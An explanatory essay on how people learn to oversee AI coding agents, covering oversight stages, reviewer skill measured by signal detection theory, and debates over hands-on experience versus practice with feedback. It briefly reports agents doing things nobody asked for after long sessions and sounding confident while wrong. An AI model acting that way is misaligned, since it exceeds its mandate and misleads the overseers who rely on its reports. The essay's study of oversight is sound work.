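# How people learn to oversee AI agents they did not build

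## What overseeing an AI agent asks of a person

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on a person's behalf, planning a series of actions and carrying them out with tools, with little direction between steps. If someone asks how to refund a customer, a chatbot explains how, whereas an agent with access to the shop's systems may issue the refund itself. The overseer is the person who directs, monitors, reviews or stops the agent and answers for the result. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. It describes a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to intervene, and then acts on that decision.

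Many people who oversee an AI agent neither trained its model nor did the work they delegated to it. People disagree about whether overseers can develop sound judgement under those conditions. Some think only people who have done the work by hand can judge it. Others think it is enough to make repeated predictions and get quick feedback on them. A third group thinks oversight should not depend on one person's judgement. These views are easier to assess with a particular job in mind.

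### One job, from the first setting to the last review

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to change its payment system so that staff can refund part of an order. The agent can read the shop's code, edit files, run tests and submit the change for approval. The developer who oversees the agent has written payment software for years but has never trained a model.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they handle such jobs. Their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, identifies four forms of oversight work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and thirteen had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers note that the four forms partly reflect their questions, which asked what people did before, during and after a run.

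Oversight starts before the agent runs, when the developer sets limits on it, which the study calls a priori control. The developer might deny the agent access to the live card-processing keys, forbid it to delete customer records, and give it a file of standing instructions that explains how the shop's code fits together. One interviewee maintained a list of things the agent must never delete, and another called the instruction file the most important asset. Others left the default settings alone. Setting limits requires prediction, because a person has to imagine that the agent might take an action before forbidding it, and the interviewees' limits did depend on failures they had met or could picture. This takes predictive understanding, the ability to say in advance what a system will do, and where it will fail, more accurately than base rates allow. If an agent fails at one job in ten,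 a person who gives every job a 10% chance of failure will be right on average but won't know which jobs to watch.

Next the developer and the agent draft a plan together, and the developer divides the job into pieces: a new database field, the call to the card processor, and the screen that staff will use. Interviewees planned this way because agents fill gaps inconsistently. One described an agent that made an important technical decision, forgot it some hours later and decided differently in another part of the project. Planning again requires prediction, and the developer must also decide how much to spell out. With too little detail the agent guesses, and with too much the developer might as well have written the code. Several interviewees admitted that they could not tell beforehand how much detail was right. In the refund job, the important detail is what the program should do when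 the card processor does not answer. If it simply tries again after a first attempt that did go through, the customer gets the money twice. A payments developer has a fair chance of anticipating this problem, but somebody new to payments may not know to look for it.

While the agent works, the overseer can watch its log and pause or stop it. This requires noticing when the agent departs from the plan, for instance by editing the module that charges cards when the plan never mentioned it. Most of the interviewees hardly did this. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small, since a run on serious company software typically lasted between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Those who did watch the agent relied on rough signs, such as an unusually long run. One had found that after half an hour to an hour the agent started doing things nobody had asked for. Correcting the agent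 midway seldom worked well, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. These findings come from short jobs over a year ago, and the study lists the lack of longer, more complex jobs as a limitation.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work after it was done. Say the refund change arrives as edits to eleven files, with every test passing. The reviewer first has to notice that something is wrong in the code that retries a failed call. They then have to work out that the code can pay a refund twice, and whether the problem lies in the plan, the agent's reading of it or the tests. Finally, they decide whether to repair the code by hand, send it back or throw it away. Sending it back makes more work because the agent may alter other things while it fixes the fault, and interviewees felt they had to reread the whole change each time. They took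 more care when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another, who was building a quick demonstration, was happy to let the agent do as it liked.

Few people can read everything at that pace, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four shortcuts. Developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They checked the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent had followed the plan. They skimmed files and summaries for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent, which the researchers read as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it to be wrong. One developer who did not know a software library said they usually had to trust the model there. Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier.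 He had read every line and the code looked fine to him, but he said he was no judge of Go.

The researchers call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, but the interviews do not show how many faults slipped past them. The refund job is an example of how the shortcuts could fail together. Developers often test payment code against a simulated card processor. Code that mishandles timeouts can pass those tests if the simulation always answers, and it can also match the plan if the plan did not mention timeouts. One interviewee argued that with good enough tests nobody would need to look at the code, provided that a human took full responsibility for the tests. That may be right, but it moves the judgement from the code to the tests, and someone still has to think of testing what happens when the processor does not answer.

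### What the overseer knows, and what "did not build" can mean

The developer in this example draws on three kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of the task, which includes code, payments and the fact about retries. The second is knowledge of how the system was built, including how the model was trained and how the software around it works, such as which tools it can call and what it drops when a session runs long. The third is knowledge of how the system tends to behave. One interviewee described feeling familiar with what the agent gets wrong and what it gets right almost every time.

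These overlap. The developer who saw agents wander after half an hour knew something about their behaviour, and he explained it by their construction, saying that too much material had piled up in the agent's context, the text it has in view while it works. The observation alone is enough reason for him to start a fresh session. The explanation, if correct, might also help him guess whether the next version will have the same trouble. Both contribute to his mental model, the working picture a person uses to predict and explain how a system behaves.

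"Did not build" therefore has two senses, and people often shift between them. An overseer may lack system-building experience, which means having trained the model or written the software that makes it an agent. One interviewee had not even chosen the model. Another team had installed the agent, and he said he just got the "end-user impact". Or an overseer may lack task experience, which means having done by hand the kind of work the agent now does. An engineer who trained the model but has never handled a refund has only system-building experience, while the shop's developer has only task experience. The shop's finance manager may have neither and still know better than both of them what a refund should do.

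An overseer with plenty of experience in a kind of work can still find a particular piece of it hard to understand when someone else made it. A programmer with more than ten years of experience told the interviewers that her understanding of agent-written code was "very surface level" because she had not created it. She once spent quite a while working out how to make a very small change, something like changing a font size.

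The three kinds of knowledge also come from different places, and some of them may not last. Task experience comes from the job and sometimes from deliberate practice, which targets a specific weakness through repetition and prompt feedback, usually under a teacher. Everyday use of an agent builds knowledge of its behaviour, but it is rarely structured in that way. Delegation may also cause skill decay, the loss of an ability that a person no longer exercises. Dhanorkar and colleagues report that developers move away from writing code as agents take it over, though a single round of interviews cannot show that anyone got worse at it. One person does not have to hold all this knowledge. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, a system's developers may monitor its technical performance against benchmarks while people who know the field judge its outputs.

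### When a yes or no is enough

Some acts of oversight require little of this knowledge. A person can press a stop button or refuse a command just because they feel uneasy, and the agent will still halt. Approval takes one keystroke. Setting sensible limits, revising a plan and finding the cause of a fault require more knowledge, because a person can't do them just by pressing a button.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that calls to "supervise, constrain, and audit" agents blur this difference. If an arrangement requires only approval or rejection, a person who understands nothing about the output can satisfy it. He describes a rubber stamp as "approval invariant to content", a yes that would have been given whatever the work contained. He does not object to short answers as such, because a one-word approval can follow real thought. It is therefore useful to ask approvers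 what would have changed their answer. A payments developer might say, "I would have refused if the retry could pay twice." Someone who cannot name such a condition may still have made the right choice, but there is no way to tell that decision from a default.

A person can also understand an agent's work only down to a certain level. Lumbroso recounts having AI collaborators build a whole mobile application in a programming language he never needed to read. He knew what people had to be able to do with the application, so he could verify whether it served its purpose by trying out each workflow and looking at screenshots. He could read and dispute the agents' technical reasons, but only somebody else could have verified them. This is one practitioner's report on his own project, with no comparison case, and he offers it only as an illustration. In the refund job, the finance manager could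 likewise order something for 50 euros in a trial copy of the shop, refund 20 and see whether 20 arrives. This would expose many faults, but it would probably miss the double payment, which happens only when the card processor fails to respond.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what has to be true of a person for oversight to reduce risk. They name four conditions:

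- Causal power is a real ability to change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would avert the harm.
- Self-control is the ability to settle on an action and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, above all the wish to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person oversees effectively if and only if all four conditions hold. The shop's developer has causal power while the change awaits approval but much less afterwards, since a stop button can't recover refunds already issued. The developer's self-control may fail late in the day, at the twentieth review. A developer whose bonus depends on shipping the feature has conflicting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the similar case of a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and check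 the selection for unfairness.

A person needs only causal power to approve or reject an agent's action, but needs epistemic access to do it well. The two may affect each other. In a drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. Those who felt less knowledgeable may not have known less, but the results suggest that people whose approval is purely formal may stop seeing the outcome as their own.

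Neither system-building experience nor task experience is among the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues say that task expertise helps and that overseers "may require a certain degree" of it. They say much the same of training that exposes people to the system's errors before they have to catch them on the job. In their view, an overseer's knowledge need not be perfect, only sufficient for the purpose. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. It does not require that they be able to build it. The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, though, and depend heavily on the word "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues keep vague on purpose because different settings need different amounts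 of knowledge. The disagreement over hands-on experience is largely about how a person acquires sufficient knowledge.

### Measuring a reviewer

A reviewer's skill is hard to judge from outside, partly because faulty actions are usually a small minority. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying signal detection theory, a standard psychological tool for this kind of problem, to people who look for errors in AI output. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a reviewer tells faulty work from sound work, from response bias, which is how readily the reviewer objects.

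In signal detection theory, every action leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Faulty actions arouse more suspicion on average, but the ranges for faulty and sound actions overlap because some sound code looks odd and some faulty code looks tidy. The reviewer flags whatever passes a personal threshold, called the criterion. Lowering it catches more faults (hits) but also flags more sound work (false alarms). Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the overlap shrinks.

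Two proportions describe the result. The hit rate H is the share of faulty actions that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound actions that the reviewer flags. From these come

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 gives 0, and 0.84 gives about 1. The first measure, d' (say "d-prime"), is sensitivity, and at 0 the reviewer cannot tell faulty from sound at all. The second, c, locates the criterion. A positive value means that the reviewer leans towards letting things pass.

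In an invented case, an agent performs 1,000 actions on the payment system, and 50 of them are faulty. A careful reviewer flags 40 of the faulty actions and 95 of the 950 sound ones, so H = 40/50 = 0.80 and F = 95/950 = 0.10. Their z values are 0.84 and −1.28, which give a d' of about 2.1 and a c of about 0.2. These values describe a good reviewer who leans slightly towards approval. Even so, colleagues might well think the reviewer fussy, since 95 of the 135 objections, about 70%, are mistaken. The share is this high because sound actions outnumber faulty ones by nineteen to one.

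Two other reviewers could be given the same 1,000 actions. One is reluctant, and sees the differences just as clearly but objects only when very suspicious. The other flags 135 actions at random, without looking at them.

| Reviewer | Faulty actions flagged (of 50) | Sound actions flagged (of 950) | Approval rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 95 | 86.5% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Reluctant | 26 | 19 | 95.5% | 2.1 | 1.0 |
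| Random | 7 | 128 | 86.5% | 0.0 | 1.1 |

The careful and random reviewers have the same approval rate, but the careful one catches 40 faults and the random one catches 7. The careful and reluctant reviewers are equally sensitive, but their approval rates differ by nine percentage points. An approval rate therefore does not show how skilled a reviewer is, and this includes the rate at which people accept an agent's requests for permission. Accuracy is hardly a better measure, because someone who approves all 1,000 actions without looking is right 95% of the time, while the careful reviewer is right 89.5% of the time.

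The right remedy for a poor reviewer depends on whether the problem is sensitivity or response bias. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often detect fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, and remedies for that would fail if the inspectors' sensitivity had dropped instead. In the payment case, telling the reluctant reviewer that a missed fault does far more harm than a delay might be enough to raise the hit rate. Telling the random reviewer the same thing would only lead to more actions being flagged at random.

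d' is independent of response bias only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both faulty and sound actions, with the same spread for each. Testing this requires graded answers, such as suspicion ratings from 1 to 6, because yes-or-no answers cannot show whether it is true. Calibration, which is how well a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right, is a separate quality. A low d' may also not be the reviewer's fault. Gaube and colleagues point out that the relevant signs have to be available before anyone can detect and interpret them. If the agent's summary leaves out the retry code, even the most experienced payments developer will miss the double refund. The signs must also be valid cues, meaning that they are reliably related to what happens next, or people cannot learn anything dependable from experience. An agent's confident tone seems to be a poor cue. One developer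 interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that his agent's explanations were wrong about 10% of the time, and said it sounded very confident even then.

The largest obstacle to calculating H is that somebody has to know which 50 actions were faulty. In daily work nobody does, because a fault the reviewer misses goes unnoticed until it does damage. An organisation that wants to measure H has to plant faults or pay for a second, more thorough inspection. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes the choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. Even a well-run test of this sort measures little besides whether the reviewer flagged the faulty action. A reviewer who flags the refund change for its untidy variable names, without realising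 that it can pay customers twice, still scores a hit.

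## The view that only people who have done the work can judge it

A payments developer who once refunded a customer twice by mistake will probably look at the retry code first in the refund change. Some programmers think people learn where to look only by doing the work. In their view, a person who has never written payment code can run the tests and read the agent's summary but can't really judge the result. They also worry about experienced developers, who get less practice once agents write the code.

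*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, applies this view to AI oversight in general. It argues that practice keeps an overseer competent and that delegation takes that practice away. The better an AI system gets, the more work people hand to it, and the less able they become to notice when it is wrong. The piece judges overseers by whether they could still do the job without the AI.

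### The paradox of supervision

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, found the same worry among its own staff (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them at length, and analysed 200,000 records of staff sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

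The study describes a "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One employee worried less about being unable to do a task alone than about being unable to use AI safely for it.

Several people described how the loss might happen. Someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and builds up a picture of the whole system along the way. When Claude goes straight to the bug, the person misses the chance to learn this. A senior engineer mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, an ability they had gained by learning software engineering "the hard way". They thought a beginner would need deliberate effort to develop it. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like an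 idea from a talented junior. According to the study, only users with experience and judgement could have seen the problem.

Other employees were less concerned. One was sure of losing skill but thought it would come back if needed. Another said that people who worry about getting rusty assume coding will return to what it was before AI, which this employee did not expect. A third felt that testing ideas faster with Claude had sped up their learning.

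All this evidence about skill is self-reported. Nobody tested whether the heaviest users of Claude caught fewer faults than their colleagues. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, begins by asking for the respondent's name. Anthropic suspects that employees who gave their names may have exaggerated Claude's benefits, in which case they may also have played down their worries. The survey also relies on people's memory of how much they used AI 12 months earlier. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, who may have had stronger opinions than most. The session records are firmer evidence, but only of delegation. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human turns in a session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. People were stepping in less often, perhaps because they had become careless or because Claude needed less help.

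Some of Anthropic's staff help to train Claude, so they have as much system-building experience as anyone. The skill that staff risk losing in the paradox is coding, which is task experience.

*Stack Underflow*, a summer 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, is a software engineer's more personal account. After more than ten years of coding, the writer took a programming test for fun and could not build a tree, a basic data structure, in Java, but could still explain the solution and even teach it. Someone who can do that might well recognise a wrong solution too, so it is unclear how much of the ability to supervise was lost. The writer fears the moment when an agent tangles the code too badly to fix it, because an engineer who has lost the skill of coding won't be able to fix it either. But the writer concedes that AI may improve fast enough that this never matters.

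### Knowledge that documents do not carry

The philosopher Michael Polanyi offered a reason why a good manual might not replace practice. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argued that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist can balance without being able to explain how. In a later paper, Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the rule that a cyclist follows without knowing it. To correct a lean, the cyclist steers towards it in a curve with radius

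r ∝ v² / α

where v is the speed and α the angle of the lean. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by memorising this.

Polanyi thought people can recognise things they cannot fully describe. They know a friend's face at a glance, but any description they gave would fit millions of other people. Medical students can read about symptoms in a textbook, but this knowledge is no use until they have learned to apply it at the bedside. They also struggle for weeks to make out the true shapes in a lung X-ray. Rules can help, but applying them well is a skill that nobody can fully explain. If he is right, a checklist of common payment faults will help an experienced reviewer more than a newcomer.

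These examples support practice in recognising things. Doctors and experts on insects learn this way, at first under a teacher, without having made the diseases or insects they identify. Polanyi also mentions chess players who get inside a master's thinking by replaying the master's games, following decisions that somebody else made. His theory leaves open whether a person must produce a kind of work to judge it.

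The computer scientist Peter Naur came closer to this view. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main result of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. In Naur's view, documents can't fully convey how each part of a program relates to the outside world, or why it is the way it is. Reading them also can't teach someone to see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, which is how a programmer knows where a change belongs.

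His main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the full program text, long design notes and access to group A's advice, but in several major cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the design and ignored features that the documentation discussed at length. Members of group A spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

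Group A acted as an overseer, judging proposals its members had not written. They could do this because they had built the program that the proposals would change. Group B's members could also program, and they went on to produce the compiler they wanted, so general task experience was not enough to spot the problem. In the online shop, a developer who built the payment system is in group A's position when the agent submits its refund change. If agents write most of the system over the next few years, there may be nobody left in that position.

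Naur said a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone, but he thought newcomers could acquire it by working closely with people who already had it. His evidence came from only two cases, which he knew from his own experience or from people directly involved.

### Three problems for plant operators

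The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied people who looked after automated industrial plants and had to take over when the automation failed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she makes separate arguments about their manual skill, knowledge and ability to monitor, and these have different consequences for overseers of AI agents.

Her argument about manual skill concerns physical control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. The argument applies only loosely to a developer, who can usually repair an agent's code without split-second timing.

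The argument about knowledge fits much better. An operator who faces an unfamiliar fault has to work out a response from what they know about the process. Bainbridge says people can retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and develop it only by using it and seeing what happens. If they get it from classroom teaching without practical exercises, they will not understand or remember much of it. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Anthropic's senior engineer had much the same worry about beginners.

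Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control on the night shift when no managers were present.

Bainbridge's argument about monitoring gives less support to the view that overseers must have done the work. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watch for more than about half an hour when the event they are watching for is rare. An expert's attention lapses too, so she concluded that automatic alarms must do this part of the job. A computer may also weigh more factors than any person can, and do it faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. Having once done the job by hand does not solve that problem. A developer who reviews finished code at least has more time than a plant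 operator.

Bainbridge wrote about industrial processes and aircraft. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies her observations to office work that agents do while a person monitors them. Her claims about memory and attention probably apply there too, but an analogy cannot show how strong the effects will be.

### The argument as premises

Put together, these ideas give an argument with five premises:

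1. An overseer must be able to recognise faults that no test or written rule anticipates. This is mostly a claim about what the role involves, though how often agents produce such faults is an empirical question.
2. Recognising these faults takes knowledge that nobody can fully write down. Polanyi defends this on philosophical grounds. How much of that knowledge a particular job requires is empirical.
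3. People gain this knowledge only by doing the work. This is empirical.
4. People lose the knowledge when they stop doing the work. This is also empirical, and researchers can check it by measuring skill before and after a period of delegation.
5. Agents take away the work that would have provided the practice. This is empirical too, and it depends on how people use agents. Some Anthropic engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to keep themselves sharp.

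If people can gain the knowledge needed to judge work only by doing it, someone who has never done the work cannot oversee an agent well. If people also lose that knowledge by delegating, experienced overseers will get worse, and few newcomers will be able to replace them.

The view depends mostly on the word "only", which is its least supported part. Polanyi, Naur and Bainbridge give good reasons to think practice teaches things that reading does not, but none of them compares people who have done a job with people who learned to judge it in some other way. Experiments with programmers can make that comparison.

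### What an experienced developer catches

Böckeler (2025), in *The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, shows more clearly what this knowledge is by listing what she had to correct over several months of using coding agents, mostly to change existing programs. She sorted the agents' mistakes by how far the damage would spread if nobody corrected them.

Some missteps only wasted Böckeler's time. In one case, an agent tried to build a package containing a program and everything it needs to run. When the build failed, the agent blamed a setting for the type of processor, but the real cause was that someone had copied in libraries made for a different type of processor. Böckeler had seen this problem many times, so she quickly redirected the agent.

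Other missteps would have caused her team trouble within weeks. When a build ran out of memory, an agent raised the memory limit without checking why the build needed so much. A colleague would later have had to deal with the underlying problem without knowing about the change.

The last group would have made the code harder to change. Agents wrote tests that duplicated existing ones, rebuilt screen components that the program already had, and added parts that nobody needed. Code like this works at first, and the problems may take weeks or months to appear. Böckeler said her more than 20 years of programming experience mattered most for this group. In the refund job, an agent might write a second refund routine because it had missed the first. Both would pass their tests, but a developer who later fixed a fault in one might not know about the other.

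Agents sometimes misunderstood what she wanted the program to do, and she said that noticing this took attention but no special development skill.

Böckeler's list covers tools from early 2025, and newer agents may no longer make some of these mistakes. It also doesn't show that a less experienced person would have missed them, since nobody else reviewed the same work. She expected new developers to learn as she had, by running into such problems themselves, but she worried that agents might produce code too quickly for a team to absorb the mistakes along the way.

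### Pilots, plant operators and editors

One objection to this view is that people routinely oversee things they did not make. Pilots fly aircraft they did not build, plant operators run control systems they did not design, and editors improve books they could not have written. If these people can do their jobs, it seems wrong to insist that an overseer must have hands-on experience.

Defenders of the view can reply that pilots learned to fly before supervising an autopilot, and that the plant operators Bainbridge worried about losing had controlled the process by hand. The World Economic Forum piece uses pilots as a model for this reason. It says they must regularly fly without the autopilot, but gives no source for the rule.

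This is a good reply, but it only supports requiring experience with the task. The pilot needs to have flown but doesn't need to have written the autopilot's software. By the same reasoning, the shop's developer needs to have written payment code but doesn't need to have trained the agent's model. The comparison gives no reason to think that an engineer who trained the model but has never worked on payments can judge the agent's work.

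Naur's view that a program's builders understand it in a way others do not gives that engineer limited help. The people who wrote the software around a model may well have a theory of that software, and be able to explain why the agent drops old material from a long session. But the model's builders can't justify each part of it in the way Naur had in mind, because training sets its internal values and no programmer chooses them one by one. And the reviewer of the refund change needs a theory of the shop's program, because that is the program it changes.

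Editors are harder to explain because some have never written a novel. The reply works for them only if judging manuscripts counts as the work. They may have learned to do that alongside a more experienced editor, much as Polanyi's doctors learned to diagnose. But if practice at judging is enough for editors, it might also be enough for someone who oversees a coding agent and has never written the code by hand.

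## The view that repeated prediction with feedback is enough

This view holds that an overseer can learn to judge an AI agent by repeatedly predicting what it will do, checking what it did, and correcting the mental model that produced the prediction. On this view, the overseer doesn't need to have built the agent or be able to do its job by hand. Similarly, an editor who has never written a novel has still made thousands of guesses about manuscripts and later found out how many were right.

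In the refund job, before opening the agent's change, the developer might write down that it is 80% likely to be sound and that any fault is probably in the retry code. The developer then reads the code and tries it out to see how good the guess was. After a few hundred guesses like this, the developer should know fairly well which jobs to worry about. People already predict many things that nobody built, such as the weather and how horses behave.

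The best argument for this view is that it can explain why hands-on experience helps. Someone who writes payment code makes small predictions all day (this will run, this will refund the customer once) and soon finds out which were wrong. If the skill comes from these corrections, writing code is just one way to get them, and perhaps a slow one. A developer may see one double refund in ten years, whereas someone who studies 200 old refund changes with known outcomes might see several in a week. People could then gain this knowledge without doing the work. But the argument assumes that practice produces the skill and that the feedback is good enough to learn from.

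### Practice aimed at a weakness

The best-known research on practice began with musicians. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) gave the name "deliberate practice" to the exercises a teacher sets a student between lessons. They wrote that such practice needs a learner who wants to improve, a task suited to what the learner already knows, immediate feedback, and repetition of the same or similar tasks. They added that even highly motivated people improve very little without adequate feedback.

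They contrasted this with ordinary work, where people stick to familiar methods because they have to perform well straight away and mistakes can have serious consequences. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two might test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, the batter gets several hundred chances to work on it. They also cited a study of typesetters who were still well short of what they could do after around ten years on the job. Once a bonus rewarded them for higher output, they raised it by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks.

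This is a problem for the view that experience of the work is enough, because ten years of writing payment code may include very little practice at finding faults in it. It is also a problem for the view that prediction is enough, if "prediction" just means supervising an agent every day. A developer who approves an agent's changes is also doing work, and is more like the batter in the game than the batter in practice.

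### The dispute over how much practice explains

Ericsson and his co-authors also claimed that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) tested that claim by pooling 88 studies. Each study gave at least one correlation, r, between hours of practice and performance. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in performance that practice explains. For games such as chess, the average r was 0.51, so practice explained about 26% of the variance.

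Macnamara and colleagues published a correction in 2018. The figures in the last column come from a later article by the same three researchers, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*

| Domain | Correlations | Participants | Variance explained (2014) | Variance explained (2020 article) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 21% | 23% |
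| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | under 1% | 1% |
| All | 157 | 11,135 | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train overseers through practice, but it comes from only seven correlations and 321 people, who worked in computer programming, military flying, soccer refereeing and insurance sales. Macnamara and her co-authors suggest that deliberate practice may be less well defined in such jobs, or that people came to the studies with different amounts of expertise.

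The figure also doesn't show how much a person gains from practising. The meta-analysis compared people who had practised more with people who had practised less, and excluded experiments that compared a trained group with an untrained one. Hambrick and colleagues stress this difference. Everyone in a group might improve greatly with practice, but hours of practice might still not predict who is best, for instance because slow learners practise more. An organisation that trains overseers mostly wants to know whether they improve.

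The meta-analysis also found that practice explained less of the variance in performance when activities were less predictable. It explained 24% in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. If an agent's failures are hard to foresee, hours of practice may explain little of the difference between good and bad overseers.

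Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that the meta-analysis had mostly measured something other than deliberate practice. It had counted any structured activity meant to improve performance, including the hours student nurses spent in lectures. They reserved the term "deliberate practice" for individual training in which a qualified teacher sets a goal the learner can picture and an exercise that gives immediate feedback and allows repeated attempts. They used "purposeful practice" for people who work alone on a weakness without a teacher, and "naive practice" for people who simply do the activity, including as their job.

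Only 14 of the correlations met their standard for deliberate or purposeful practice. Across those 14, practice explained 29% of the variance in performance, which rose to 61% after a correction for unreliable measurement. The correction uses a reliability of 0.6 for people's estimates of their past practice and 0.8 for the measures of performance. If both were 0.8, the figure would be roughly 45%. The correction also assumes that errors in memory make the link look weaker than it is. But in the original meta-analysis, practice explained only 5% of the variance in studies that logged it as it happened, against 20% in studies that interviewed people about it afterwards. The logged studies may have differed in other ways, but their results don't suggest that better records would raise the figure.

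Hambrick and colleagues accuse Ericsson of changing the definition of deliberate practice. At times he had written that performers could design it themselves, and at other times that a teacher had to. In an earlier comment on the meta-analysis, he rejected 87 of its 88 studies, including some he had conducted himself and previously cited as support. Their criticism seems fair, because it is hard to test a theory if studies count only when they support it.

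Neither side has much evidence about professional judgement, though. No study of a profession passed Ericsson and Harwell's criteria, so their higher figure comes from games, music, sport and one study of spelling contests. The soccer referees in the original set are the closest to overseers, since they judge what other people do. According to Ericsson and Harwell, the hours those referees reported were mostly irrelevant to making accurate calls, and the researchers who studied the referees recommended looking for ways to practise decisions outside matches. The small correlation for referees therefore can't show whether practice at judging makes people better judges.

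Practice without a coach was almost as strongly related to performance (r = 0.51) as practice with one (r = 0.56), and the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly encouraging for people who oversee agents, since few of them have a coach. But with only 14 correlations, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

### When experience teaches

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition is often wrong, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts whose intuition was very good. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and mostly found that they didn't. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. Something in the situation serves as a cue, and the cue brings back what the expert has learned. This can work only under two conditions:

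- The environment has to contain valid cues.
- The person has to have had a chance to learn them, through long practice and feedback that is both rapid and unambiguous.

Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision-making develops only under conditions that can be specified. Kahneman and Klein add that where simple, valid cues exist, people will find them if they get enough experience and rapid feedback. The prediction view depends on a very similar claim, and a person can get both the experience and the feedback without having built the thing they judge.

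Some nurses who cared for newborn babies in intensive care could spot a life-threatening infection before a blood test confirmed it. At first they could not explain how they did it, as Polanyi would have expected. But when researchers questioned them closely about particular cases, the nurses could describe quite a lot of what they knew. The researchers drew up a list of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature, and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. They checked the list with nurses at another hospital and turned it into a training programme for new staff. The programme became widely used, though that alone does not prove that new nurses caught more infections.

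In other fields, no amount of practice helps. Public information is unlikely to predict how a particular share will do, because the price would already reflect it, so years of trading don't give anyone reliable intuition about which shares will do well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political and economic experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term forecasts of political events. But practice can still help when a valid cue doesn't guarantee the outcome. Good poker players lose many hands, but they get better at judging which bets are worth making.

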